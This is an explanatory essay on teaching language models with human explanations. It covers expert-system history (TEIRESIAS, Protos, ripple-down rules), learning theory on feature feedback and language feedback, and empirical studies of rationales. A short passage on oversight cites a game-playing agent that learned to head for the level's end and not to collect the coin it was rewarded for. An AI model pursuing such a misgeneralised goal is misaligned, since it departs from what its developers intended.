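# Learning from human explanations: whether language models can ask people for reasons, keep them and reuse them

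## What it would mean for a model to learn a person's reasons

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or reply to text. Organisations now use these models for routine judgements, such as whether a comment breaks a site's rules or whether a payment needs a closer look. People usually teach a model to make these judgements by showing it cases with the right answers. Learning from human explanations is the attempt to teach it with the reasons for those answers as well. In the most ambitious version, the model works out when it needs a reason, asks a person for one, keeps the reply and applies it to later cases.

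Suppose a company has a language model check its employees' expense claims. The travel policy rules out personal spending at weekends. An employee claims for a dinner with a client on a Sunday. The model leans towards refusing but is unsure, so it sends the claim to an expert in the finance department and asks what to do and why. She replies that the company should pay because the client chose the date, and weekend spending should be judged by whether the employee had a choice. A month later, an employee claims for a hotel room on a Saturday night, and nobody has told the model anything about hotels.

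The answer "pay" is a *label*, the correct answer for one case, given without a reason. The rest of the reply is an *explanation*, a person's statement, in words, of why the case has that answer. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines explanations as answers to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" and calls labels alone the minimum supervision a learner can get. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) uses the word more broadly to include highlights, which are words in the input that a person marks as important. A highlight on the dinner claim could pick out "Sunday" and "client", but not the point about choice, because that point appears nowhere in the claim.

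The expert is the *teacher*, and a question the model sends her is a *query*, which takes some of her time to answer. Researchers who cannot get many hours of an expert's time often use a *simulated teacher*, a program or another model that answers in the expert's place.

One explanation settles only a few cases. The expert presumably knows much more, for example that choice matters for weekends but not for alcohol, that a manager has to approve anything above a certain sum, and that the rules differ for staff who live abroad. An *explanatory framework* is a connected set of reasons, with their scope and exceptions, that settles many cases, including ones nobody has seen yet. Psychological research suggests that explanations may lead towards frameworks. *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* (2010), a paper on how people learn categories, proposes that explaining something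 pushes a learner to fit it into a unifying pattern. Still, the expert has stated only part of the framework, and the model has to infer the rest or ask again.

*Transfer* is the correct use of an explanation on cases that differ from the one it was given for. The dinner can't test transfer because the explanation reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal warn that people's free-form explanations tend to reveal the label, so a model that reads one and then gets the same case right may only have copied the answer. The hotel claim is a better test, but a single hotel claim is still a weak test, as three lessons the model might have drawn from the dinner show.

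| What the model learned | Sunday dinner with a client | Saturday hotel; the client had set a site visit for early Sunday | Saturday hotel; the work ended on Friday and the employee stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for client dinners, even on Sundays | pay | no answer | no answer |
| The company pays for weekend spending on client business trips | pay | pay | pay |
| The company pays for weekend spending if the employee had no choice about the date | pay | pay | refuse |

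All three lessons give the same answer for the dinner. Testing the model on a hotel room that the client's timetable made necessary would show whether it remembered only the case, but not whether it learned the second lesson or the third. Telling those two apart requires a claim that looks much the same on the surface but for which the reason leads to the opposite answer.

It also matters whether the lesson is kept in the model's input, in its weights or in a separate store. If the expert's sentence is in the input along with the hotel claim, the model can use it by *in-context learning*, which means drawing on information in the input without any change to the model itself. The model no longer has the lesson once the sentence is removed. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A lesson learned this way is part of the model,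 but no one can find the expert's sentence by inspecting the weights. An *explanation memory* is a store of explanations outside the model, which the system searches when a new case arrives. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate work, describes this kind of memory by three operations (storage, access and update) and has a category for past evaluations that a system has turned into knowledge for later cases. Such a memory usually still depends on in-context learning, because the system copies what it finds into the model's input.

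### The steps, and how each can fail

The model predicts an answer, detects that the prediction is uncertain, asks a person and receives a reason. It then stores the reason, applies it to a later case, and revises it when it meets an exception. A few systems carry out all of these steps, including the one in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was built to screen customers of a payment service.

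A wrong prediction does little harm at the start if the model flags it as doubtful. A *confident error*, a wrong prediction that the model does not mark as uncertain, is more harmful because the model doesn't ask the expert about it. If the model had read "weekend" in the policy and refused the dinner without hesitation, the expert would never have heard of the claim and the model would not have learned the missing reason. But if the model asks about everything, the expert might as well check the claims herself. Formal versions of the problem therefore assign a penalty to each query and cap the total, and the model has to get as many cases right as it can within that cap.

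The wording of the query also matters. "Should the company pay?" gets only a label, and "Is this because the client is important?" encourages a busy person to say yes. A more useful query states what the model could not determine, in this case whether the weekend rule is about the day of the week or about something the day usually indicates.

A reply can contain the right label and a poor explanation. Hartmann and Sonntag repeat a warning from earlier work that explaining a case takes deeper knowledge than labelling it. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. If the expert had written only "the client chose the date", the model would have had to guess which general consideration that fact was an example of. Even a true and complete explanation wastes time if it gives the model nothing new. Hase and Bansal point out that a model may already know what the person tells it, or be able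 to infer it from the case.

Storing the reason raises the question of how generally it applies, which courts have long faced with past rulings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses a case in which someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The facts could support a rule about beverages, one about consumables, or one about any article for human use. Lawyers look to the judgment as a whole, because the court's reasoning tends to support one level of generality over the others.

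The expense model has the same problem, with less text to learn from. "Pay for Sunday dinners with clients" is too narrow to help with the hotel, while "pay for whatever the employee had no choice about" is so broad that it would cover replacing stolen phones. One practical filter comes from *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on memory in systems of several AI agents. Its instructions allow a rule into memory only if the rule stays useful without the names, values, answers and wording of the case it came from. The expert's point about choice still makes sense without the client, the Sunday and the dinner, but removing those details from "pay for Sunday dinners with clients" leaves nothing to store. The filter catches rules that are too narrow, but rules that are too broad pass it easily.

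When the hotel claim arrives, the system may fail to find the reason, since a Saturday hotel and a Sunday dinner have few words in common. Or the system may find the reason, but the model may misapply it. The claim form may not show whether the employee had a choice. A model that has understood the reason would recognize that it needs to know why the employee stayed on Saturday. Recognizing this seems a fairly good sign of understanding, but counting correct answers would not detect it.

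Finally, the model has to handle exceptions. Suppose a client insists on a Sunday meeting, leaving the employee no choice, but the client's contract already covers the meal. The company should not pay twice. Common-law courts handle such cases by *distinguishing*: the later court declines to follow a ruling that seems to apply, by pointing to a further fact and making a narrower ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal constraints on the practice. The new ruling must keep the factors of the old one, and it must remain consistent with the result in the old case. Both carry over well to a model's saved reasons. The revised entry would say that the company pays for weekend spending when the employee had no choice about the date, unless someone else is already paying, and the company would still pay for the earlier Sunday dinner. A careless revision breaks one of the constraints,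 for example by dropping the condition about choice or by saving the new claim as a separate case with no link to the reason it limits. If the finance department changes its policy outright, the model has to mark the old reason as no longer valid instead of narrowing it, just as courts treat overruling a decision as separate from distinguishing it.

### Faithful report and faithful use

The reason the expert gave might not be her real one. She may have approved the dinner because the client is the company's largest, and made the remark about choice because it came to mind when the model asked her to justify herself. A person's explanation is a *faithful report* if it names what actually produced their judgement.

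In research on explaining models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the output. An explanation can have either without the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Much the same distinction applies to people's explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including teaching, assigning blame, and justification or persuasion. When asked the same question, an expert may answer to defend a decision or to train a junior colleague.

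*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu under which a model's explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, without being a sound argument for that answer. The same applies to people. "The client is our largest" could be the expert's real reason and still be a bad one, while the remark about choice could be an afterthought that states the company's policy correctly. How much an unfaithful report matters depends on what the model is meant to do. A good reason that didn't influence the expert may be enough for a model that applies the policy. But a model meant to predict this expert's decisions will go wrong when a small client picks a Sunday, if the expert was really swayed by the client's size.

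*Faithful use* means that a model's prediction depends on the explanation that the model was given or that it cites. The model might approve the hotel room and quote the expert's reason when it would have approved the room anyway, because the sum was small or because most hotel claims are fine. Someone could check for this by changing the stored reason, for instance to "what matters is whether the client was present", and giving the model a version of the claim for which the two reasons lead to different answers. If the decision stays the same, it did not depend on the quoted reason. The two properties are independent, because a model can faithfully use a reason that the expert made up or ignore one that she reported accurately.

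### Why this matters for training and oversight

The same labels can fit many different rules, and the problems this causes often appear only after training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how one training process can return many predictors that score equally well on test data from the training domain but behave very differently in use. In an example from *NL-PAC* (2026), an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe leaves open whether sarcastic attacks count. If the labels come from a source that has no information about which reading was meant, collecting more of them may never resolve the question, but one sentence from the person who wrote the instruction could. The stakes are higher with systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that is rewarded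 for collecting a coin but learns to head for the end of the level, because the two went together during training. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a related argument in January 2026 when it replaced a list of standalone principles for Claude with a document that explains its reasons. It argued that models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour in order to generalise to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that demonstrations of the desired behaviour are often insufficient.

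Stored reasons are attractive for oversight because people can read them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in the human judgements that training relies on. If the expert does favour large clients, that preference is hard to spot in a thousand labels, but a manager can easily notice an explanation-memory entry reading "pay if the client is important" and delete it. Reasons are harder to audit than fixed rules, however, because applying them takes judgement. Anthropic concedes in Claude's constitution that relying on judgement gives up some of the predictability and ease of evaluation that rules offer, and an auditor would find "no weekend meals" simpler to check than "whether the employee had a choice". A readable memory also helps only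 if the model's decisions actually depend on it. If the model never based its decisions on the entry about important clients, or if fine-tuning has already put the same preference into its weights, it will go on paying those claims after the manager deletes the entry.

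## Earlier programs that asked experts for their reasons

Decades before language models, researchers built programs that asked experts for reasons, stored the replies and applied them to later cases. The programs' decisions always depended on the stored replies, because they had nothing else to base them on. An early ancestor was the Advice Taker, which the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed at a symposium in England in November 1958. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described it as a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky called it a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as commands. A person would tell the program a fact instead of rewriting its code, and the program would work out the immediate consequences. The Advice Taker relied on the person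 to volunteer advice. Programs that worked out what to ask came in the 1970s.

### Tracing a mistake back to a missing rule

MYCIN was a medical program that questioned a doctor about a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. It used if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. Building such a set of rules could take several person-years, and because medical experts rarely knew how to program, a programmer usually had to translate for them. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program meant to do much of the programmer's job.

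In the session that Davis reproduces, MYCIN attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS first displayed the rule that had led to *Pseudomonas*. This rule gave weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if, among other conditions, the organism's family was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have identified this family but had not applied, and the expert agreed that neither fitted the patient. A rule had to be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would lead to Enterobacteriaceae in this case.

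Davis contrasts using TEIRESIAS with asking an expert "What should I know about the patient?" With TEIRESIAS, the expert sees the facts of the case, the rules the program used and the point where its reasoning went wrong, and only has to supply what the program lacked. This is much easier than answering the general question, particularly if the expert has never put the rule into words.

The expert typed a rule with two conditions, one about the type of infection and one about the culture coming from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS had no parser and relied on keywords, so it turned the two conditions into four, partly because "infection" matched the descriptions of two different attributes. The expert corrected this. TEIRESIAS then compared the rule with a statistical summary of existing rules and reported that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body. It suggested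 "the gut", taken from the patient's record, and the expert agreed. When MYCIN ran the case again, all three errors were gone, because identifying the family also triggered a rule for the two missing bacteria.

The condition about the gut shows how easily a rule picks up a detail of the case that prompted it. Davis calls it a plausible guess and admits that the right condition may be more general. TEIRESIAS also made the expert say why the rule was needed, because people on the project had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make no sense. The reason it saved here was that the system had failed to identify the family and so had named the wrong organism. That explains why someone changed the program but not why a sterile site points to that family of bacteria, and MYCIN could not have used an explanation of that link anyway.

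The session is weak evidence that the method works. Davis created the error by deleting an existing rule, played the expert himself and reported no test of accuracy. He thought that adding one rule at a time suited the later stages of development, when only a few rules are missing. TEIRESIAS could also list the topics on which it had the fewest rules and offer to learn about them, but Davis conceded that this count does not show how many rules a topic needs.

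### Explaining why a case belongs to a category

*Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases* (Bareiss, Porter and Murray, 1989) describes Protos, a program that learned from an expert teacher to diagnose hearing disorders. Protos stored example cases along with the teacher's explanations of how each case's features related to its diagnosis. The teacher had to write the explanations in a fixed language, using relations such as "causes", qualifiers such as "usually", and medical terms that the teacher supplied.

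Early in its training, Protos received the case of a patient with mild hearing loss, a history of noise and a "notch at 4k" in the hearing test. The other results resembled a stored case of a normal ear, so Protos suggested that diagnosis. The teacher rejected it. Protos asked whether any of the three unmatched features ruled out a normal ear, and the teacher said that all of them did. After failing to find a match for its second guess, Protos asked for the diagnosis, which was noise damage to the inner ear. It then asked how each feature was relevant. The teacher explained, for example, that noise damage usually causes the notch. Protos turned the explanations into links from features to the diagnosis and stored the case as its first example of noise damage.

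Bareiss and colleagues later gave the same patient's case to a copy of Protos that had learned from 175 cases but had not stored this one. It found an earlier case of noise damage, in which the hearing loss was moderate instead of mild. Protos could still match the two because the teacher had once explained that mild and moderate loss are sometimes interchangeable for this diagnosis. Reusing that explanation for another patient is a simple form of transfer, but in the same session the teacher had to explain that "notch at 4k" means the same as "notch 4k".

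Protos trained on 200 cases, about as many as an audiologist sees in graduate school. It classified 82% of them correctly while learning, not counting the 24 that introduced a new diagnosis, and then got all 26 test cases right. The perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy, because the test cases covered only 6 of the 24 diagnoses and a program that is wrong one time in ten would still get 26 cases in a row right about 6% of the time. Bareiss and colleagues did not compare Protos with a version that learned from labels alone, so the contribution of the explanations is unknown. The teacher's work did not clearly shrink during training. The teacher discussed an average of 1.7 matches per case with Protos over the first 50 cases and 1.9 over the last 50, although this fell to 1.1 in the test.

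Protos detected a conflict between explanations only if the conflict led to a poor diagnosis. KI, a botany prototype from the same group, looked for conflicts as soon as someone entered new information. When an engineer entered that some seeds lack endosperm, the tissue that feeds the embryo, KI inferred that their embryos would starve. The engineer replied that the embryos survive, and KI asked whether they get their food from photosynthesis. KI could ask this only because it already had a large store of botanical knowledge.

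### Storing a correction as an exception

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney spent years maintaining an early program for interpreting thyroid tests. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, the group noticed that experts justify a judgement instead of reporting how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context. The group's method, ripple-down rules, therefore asks for a justification only when the expert corrects a mistake, and applies it only in the context where the mistake occurred.

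Suppose the expense system has a single rule, which refuses weekend spending. The expert wrote it when an employee claimed for a cinema ticket on a Saturday, and it now refuses the Sunday dinner with the client. The expert changes the answer to "pay", and the system lists how the dinner differs from the cinema ticket: it took place on a Sunday, it was a meal, a client was present, and the client had set the date. She picks the last difference as the condition for a new rule. The basic requirement, given by Preston, Compton and colleagues in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, is that the new rule must be true of the new case and false of the earlier one. The system attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception and stores the dinner with it. If the client's contract already covers a later Sunday meal, the expert adds an exception to the exception.

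| Rule | When the system checks it | Condition | Answer | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | the spending was at a weekend | refuse | Saturday cinema ticket |
| 2 | if rule 1 applies | the client set the date | pay | Sunday dinner |
| 3 | if rule 2 applies | the client's contract covers the cost | refuse | Sunday meal under the contract |

The last rule that applies gives the answer. These rules correctly approve the Saturday hotel before the client's Sunday site visit and refuse the one where the employee stayed on. But the expert's actual principle, whether the employee had a choice, is not in the table because the claim form has no field for it. If a conference organiser sets a Saturday date, the system will refuse the claim and the expert will have to add another exception. She could also have picked "a client was present", which is true of the dinner and false of the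 cinema ticket. The system would have accepted that condition, because its check protects old decisions but can't distinguish a good reason from an accidental difference. It would then have refused the hotel before the site visit.

Kang and colleagues tested how much the choice of reason matters, using simulated teachers on chess endgames, tic-tac-toe and thyroid tests. The teachers took their reasons from rules that a machine-learning program had derived from the full data. Ripple-down systems built with these teachers made about as many errors on new cases as machine learning used directly. Systems built with a teacher that picked differences at random made more errors, even though their rules passed the same check.

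The method's first large application was PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that PEIRS had about 2,000 rules, roughly 200 of which existed before routine use began. A trainee pathologist wrote the rules. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case, but a later version allows several. This means comparing a new rule with many stored cases, though Preston and colleagues report that experts usually wrote a precise enough rule after seeing two or three.

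Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of PEIRS, has since sold the method to laboratories. Its pathologist users take a median of a minute or two to add a rule. Writing rules for one collection, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years, took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in later years. These figures come largely from the company and from Compton, who owns a small share of it. They measure effort and don't show how often the comments were right.

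The appendix also describes a comparison more relevant to transfer, in which IBM researchers cleaned up Indian street addresses with ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. The appendix suggests that the rules did better because they reflected an understanding of what an address should be. This is plausible, although the IBM team had also added dictionaries and some rules that did not come from corrections.

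Ripple-down rules depend on someone noticing mistakes. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, tried to reduce this checking by having the system warn when a case contained a value it had not seen before with the same sequence of rules. When a human expert rebuilt 600 medical rules, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered a needless warning. In a larger test on 21,822 thyroid cases, a simulated teacher corrected only the errors that came with a warning. The system gave needless warnings in about 15% of cases and no warning for 14% of its errors. Even when the teacher corrected every error, 8% of errors came without a warning. In nearly all of these, several results were slightly abnormal but none was unusual on its own.

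### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The *knowledge acquisition bottleneck* is the difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into a program and keeping it up to date. *Ripple down rules*, a paper on PEIRS, describes both tasks as major problems even in interpreting laboratory data, where medical expert systems had done best. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, told CAP Today, a trade magazine, that the technology was "the little [inference] engine that couldn't".

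If adding a rule takes two minutes, the expert's time can't be the whole explanation. The surrounding software was a large part of the problem. Preston and colleagues note that someone still has to design the data fields and the interface before an expert can start. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases. The method also spread mostly through personal contact. In all but one of the industrial applications in the appendix, someone with direct experience of ripple-down rules had promoted them. However, the appendix covers only systems that reached routine use, so it is a poor guide to why others failed.

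With language models, experts don't need formal notation, and nobody has to hand-build a program to interpret their replies. An expert can write "the client chose the date", and a model can recognize that "notch at 4k" and "notch 4k" mean the same thing without a rule for it. Models are also less limited by data fields, because they can read the email in which the client proposed Sunday. With a language model, the expense expert could have stated her real principle instead of choosing the nearest box on the form.

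Experts still have to give their time, mainly because someone has to find the mistakes. Tacit knowledge, which experts use but can't readily put into words, is also still a problem. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes a language-model agent for bank managers that retrieved the right figures but could not explain why a region was missing its target, because nobody had specified which causes it should consider. Yu and Zhao argue that experts often can't spell out such causal knowledge and instead say that they "just see the pattern". Their evidence is one pilot project without a rigorous evaluation, but Davis made much the same complaint in 1979.

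Conflicting rules may be harder to manage with a language model. A ripple-down system rejects any new rule that would change the answer to a stored case. A model given a hundred explanations in plain English offers no such guarantee. One new sentence could change its answers to old cases without anyone noticing, so the developers would have to rerun the stored cases after every addition. They could instead put ripple-down rules around the model, so that its answer stands unless an expert's rule overrides it. *Paul Compton's home page* describes this arrangement for other software, including a machine-learning system for credit risk. With these rules, the expense expert could be sure that her exceptions held, but she would again have to choose among fields on a form.

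## What a reason adds to a label

The tests of Protos left open how much explanations add to labels. In a simple enough setting, arithmetic gives the answer.

Suppose an expense form has 20 yes/no fields, such as whether the client set the date and whether the claim includes alcohol. The company pays if three particular fields have the right values, but the model doesn't know which fields or which values. There are 1,140 ways to pick three fields out of 20 and eight ways to set their values, which makes 9,120 possible rules. In the worst case, each yes/no label rules out at most half of the remaining rules. Thirteen labels can tell apart only 8,192 rules, so the model may need at least 14, even if it can make up any claim and ask about it.

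Now the expert approves one claim. That claim has the values the rule requires, so the label "pay" leaves one candidate rule for each choice of three fields, or 1,140 in all. The model would still need at least 11 more labels in the worst case. If the expert also names the three fields, only one rule is left. If the expert names just one of them, 171 rules are left. Adding "because it includes alcohol" to the label "refuse" also cuts the number of remaining rules, from 7,980 to 684.

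The calculation assumes that the model is given the form of the rule and that the expert is right. If she names two correct fields and one wrong one, the model is left with a single false rule. If all combinations of values were equally common, that rule would misjudge one claim in eight, which is no better than refusing every claim. A model given only the label would still have 1,140 candidate rules, so there would be a reason to ask again.

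### Naming a difference between two cases

Experts may find it hard to list everything that matters, but they can often say why one case differs from another. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) works out what a learner can do with such answers. In each round, the learner predicts a label for a new case and cites an earlier case with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two cases. For example, if the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. Some mammals live in water too, but the feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses.

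The guarantee requires all cases to fall into *m* groups, each with a single label. For any two groups with different labels, a single feature must be true of every case in one group and false of every case in the other, and the teacher must always name such a feature. The learner doesn't need to know the groups.

The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to a stored case, and gives a default answer if no rule applies. When the default is wrong, the learner stores the new case with a rule whose only condition is the feature the teacher names. When a rule is wrong, the learner adds a condition excluding cases with the feature the teacher names. Every mistake therefore adds one condition. Each group can produce at most one rule, and each rule can have at most *m* conditions, where *m* is the number of groups, because each condition after the first permanently excludes another whole group.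 The learner therefore makes at most *m*² mistakes, or 100 for ten groups, however many features the cases have. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that an unlucky sequence of cases can cause at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 mistakes, or 36 for ten groups.

For problems with only two labels, a variant of the method does better. If the true rule is a list of *m* alternatives with *k* conditions each, the learner makes at most *m*(*k* + 1) mistakes. The expense rule above has one alternative with three conditions, so the limit is 4. The limit would still be 4 if the form had a million fields, but a learner given only labels would then need at least 61 answers in the worst case. In a small demonstration on 101 animals in seven classes, the original algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, even though the simulated teacher picked at random among the features that separated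 the two animals.

Ripple-down rules use the same kind of reason from experts but check it less strictly. "A client was present" passes their check, but under this theory it would have to separate a whole group of claims the company pays from a whole group it refuses. If the expert mentions only accidental differences, the groups may shrink to single cases, which would make *m* the number of cases and the limit on mistakes useless.

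Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, extended the theory to any kind of teacher and showed how much reasons can add to labels. In their example, each case has infinitely many yes/no features, and the label is the value of one of them. With labels alone, an adversary who chooses the cases can make the learner wrong in every round forever, because infinitely many features always fit the labels so far. A learner who also gets reasons makes only one mistake, because the teacher's reply names the feature.

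Reasons are also riskier than labels if the teacher is unreliable. Suppose a learner would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, but the teacher gives a faulty reply in *k* rounds. Bar Oz and colleagues have the learner start afresh whenever it has made more than *d* mistakes, because at least one reply must have been faulty. The learner then makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes, which is 65 if *d* is 10 and *k* is 5. For some problems no method does much better, so each faulty reply adds about *d* mistakes, whereas for a learner that has only labels, each additional faulty label adds little more than one mistake in the long run.

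That result comes from an artificial problem in which the reasons, like pieces of a secret code, mean nothing until the learner has collected *d* of them. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proves that when cases fall into groups as Dasgupta and colleagues assume, the number of mistakes does not depend on the number of features, even with an imperfect teacher. With the algorithm from *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022), a faulty reply adds on the order of *m* mistakes instead of *m*².

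A learner can also protect itself from false reasons by testing them before relying on them. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that extracts constraints from a teacher's comments and treats them as proposals to be checked. On a film-recommendation task, the method succeeded within 20 attempts in 73% of runs, compared with 42% for the best ordinary prompting method. As long as its check for false constraints was reliable, the method also handled corrupted constraints better than one that simply accumulated them.

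### Feedback in any words

A teacher in these models can name only features that are already defined. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, let the teacher give any text as feedback. The learner chooses an action, such as an answer to a problem, and receives a comment. Each action also has a score, which the learner must maximise but never sees. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that would determine both the scores and the comments if it were true, such as a description of the films a user enjoys.

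Xu and colleagues make three assumptions. First, the learner can work out how any action would score under any hypothesis. Second, it has a *verifier*, a way of measuring how badly a hypothesis fits a comment. The verifier can provide evidence against a hypothesis but can't prove one. Third, the comments are unbiased, which means that on average no rival hypothesis fits them better than the true one. The expense expert would violate the third assumption if she favoured large clients but always talked about the employee's choice. Her comments would then fit the wrong hypothesis best, and collecting more of them would not help.

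The measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still surprise the learner, because two hypotheses that fit all the earlier comments predict clearly different scores for it. Xu and colleagues calculate it for a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of steps. The last column below gives its value for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

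| What the teacher says after an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options to the power of steps | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | steps | 5 |
| The whole solution | nothing | 1 |

Locating the mistake gives by far the largest saving, and TEIRESIAS made its expert's work easier in the same way. The full solution in the bottom row is the best possible feedback only because the learner in this example has a single problem to solve. Without a reason, a solution amounts to a long label and may not help with the next problem.

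Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the comments poorly. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest score that any remaining hypothesis predicts. Over *T* attempts, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action grows roughly as *T* to the power of 3/4, multiplied by the square root of the difficulty and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, comments are never harder to learn from than scores, provided the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the scores would.

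In practice, a language model has to stand in for both the hypothesis set and the verifier. Such a version of HELiX earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But Xu and colleagues concede that it relies on the model to suggest varied, plausible hypotheses and to score actions fairly, and that the evidence on whether models can suggest such hypotheses is mixed. Their measure of difficulty can also be misleading. If the teacher reveals the best action but not the other scores, the measure can be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment.

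### The cost of highlights

These theorems count mistakes and attempts but not the teacher's time. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) measured both accuracy and time for highlights, the simplest kind of reason. Annotators marked the phrases that justified calling a film review positive or negative. For each highlight, the researchers made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained a classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%.

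Adding highlights took three of the four annotators in the timing study very roughly twice as long, and the fourth more than four times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 1,600 plain ones. The highlighted reviews gave an accuracy of 89.3% and the plain ones 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two test reviews. So for a fixed amount of an annotator's time, adding highlights was at best slightly better than labeling more reviews. Highlights are more attractive when cases are scarce, because they help a learner get more from the cases it already has.

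Highlights also don't show how the evidence bears on the verdict. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later treated highlights as indirect evidence of how words should be weighed. They modelled how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose what to highlight, then inferred the weights from the highlights.

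### When an explanation is redundant

A sentence can state the connection that a highlight leaves out. Hase and Bansal distinguish three ways for a model to learn from an explanation. When the explanation is an *input*, the model reads the expert's remark about choice with the hotel claim when it decides. When it is a *target*, the model learns to write the remark along with the label "pay". When it is a *prior*, the remark shapes which models the training favours. For example, the developers might use the remark to require that changing the day of the week does not change the decision if the employee had no choice. The copies with missing phrases that Zaidan and colleagues used also work as a prior.

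Training a model to write people's explanations had not made its labels more accurate in any of the studies Hase and Bansal reviewed, so they used explanations as inputs instead. Their system retrieves explanations of earlier cases and adds them to the new case. It never retrieves the new case's own explanation, which could reveal the label.

An invented counting task makes it possible to control what an explanation contributes. Each case is a sequence of 20 numbers. The first is an index that stands for a hidden set of four numbers, and the second shows which two of the four to compare. For example, index 962 stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second number is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence has more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s. The explanation gives the index and its four numbers.

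Hase and Bansal trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 5,000 sequences with 500 different indexes. It got about 62% of new sequences right without explanations, where guessing would get 50%, and over 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations gave only 87%, so in this task the explanations helped more than the extra labels.

The advantage depended on having few cases for each rule. With 500 indexes, each had only ten sequences, too few for the model to work out which numbers mattered. With only a handful of indexes, each had a thousand or more sequences, and the model did as well without being given the hidden numbers as with them, because it could infer from the labels everything an explanation would have added.

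Explanations also helped much less with unfamiliar cases than the earlier 37 percentage points. When the test used indexes that had not appeared in training, no stored explanation was exactly right. Retrieval then improved accuracy by about 8 points if similar indexes stood for similar numbers, and by about 4 points if they didn't. This test is closer to the kind of transfer that the hotel claim requires.

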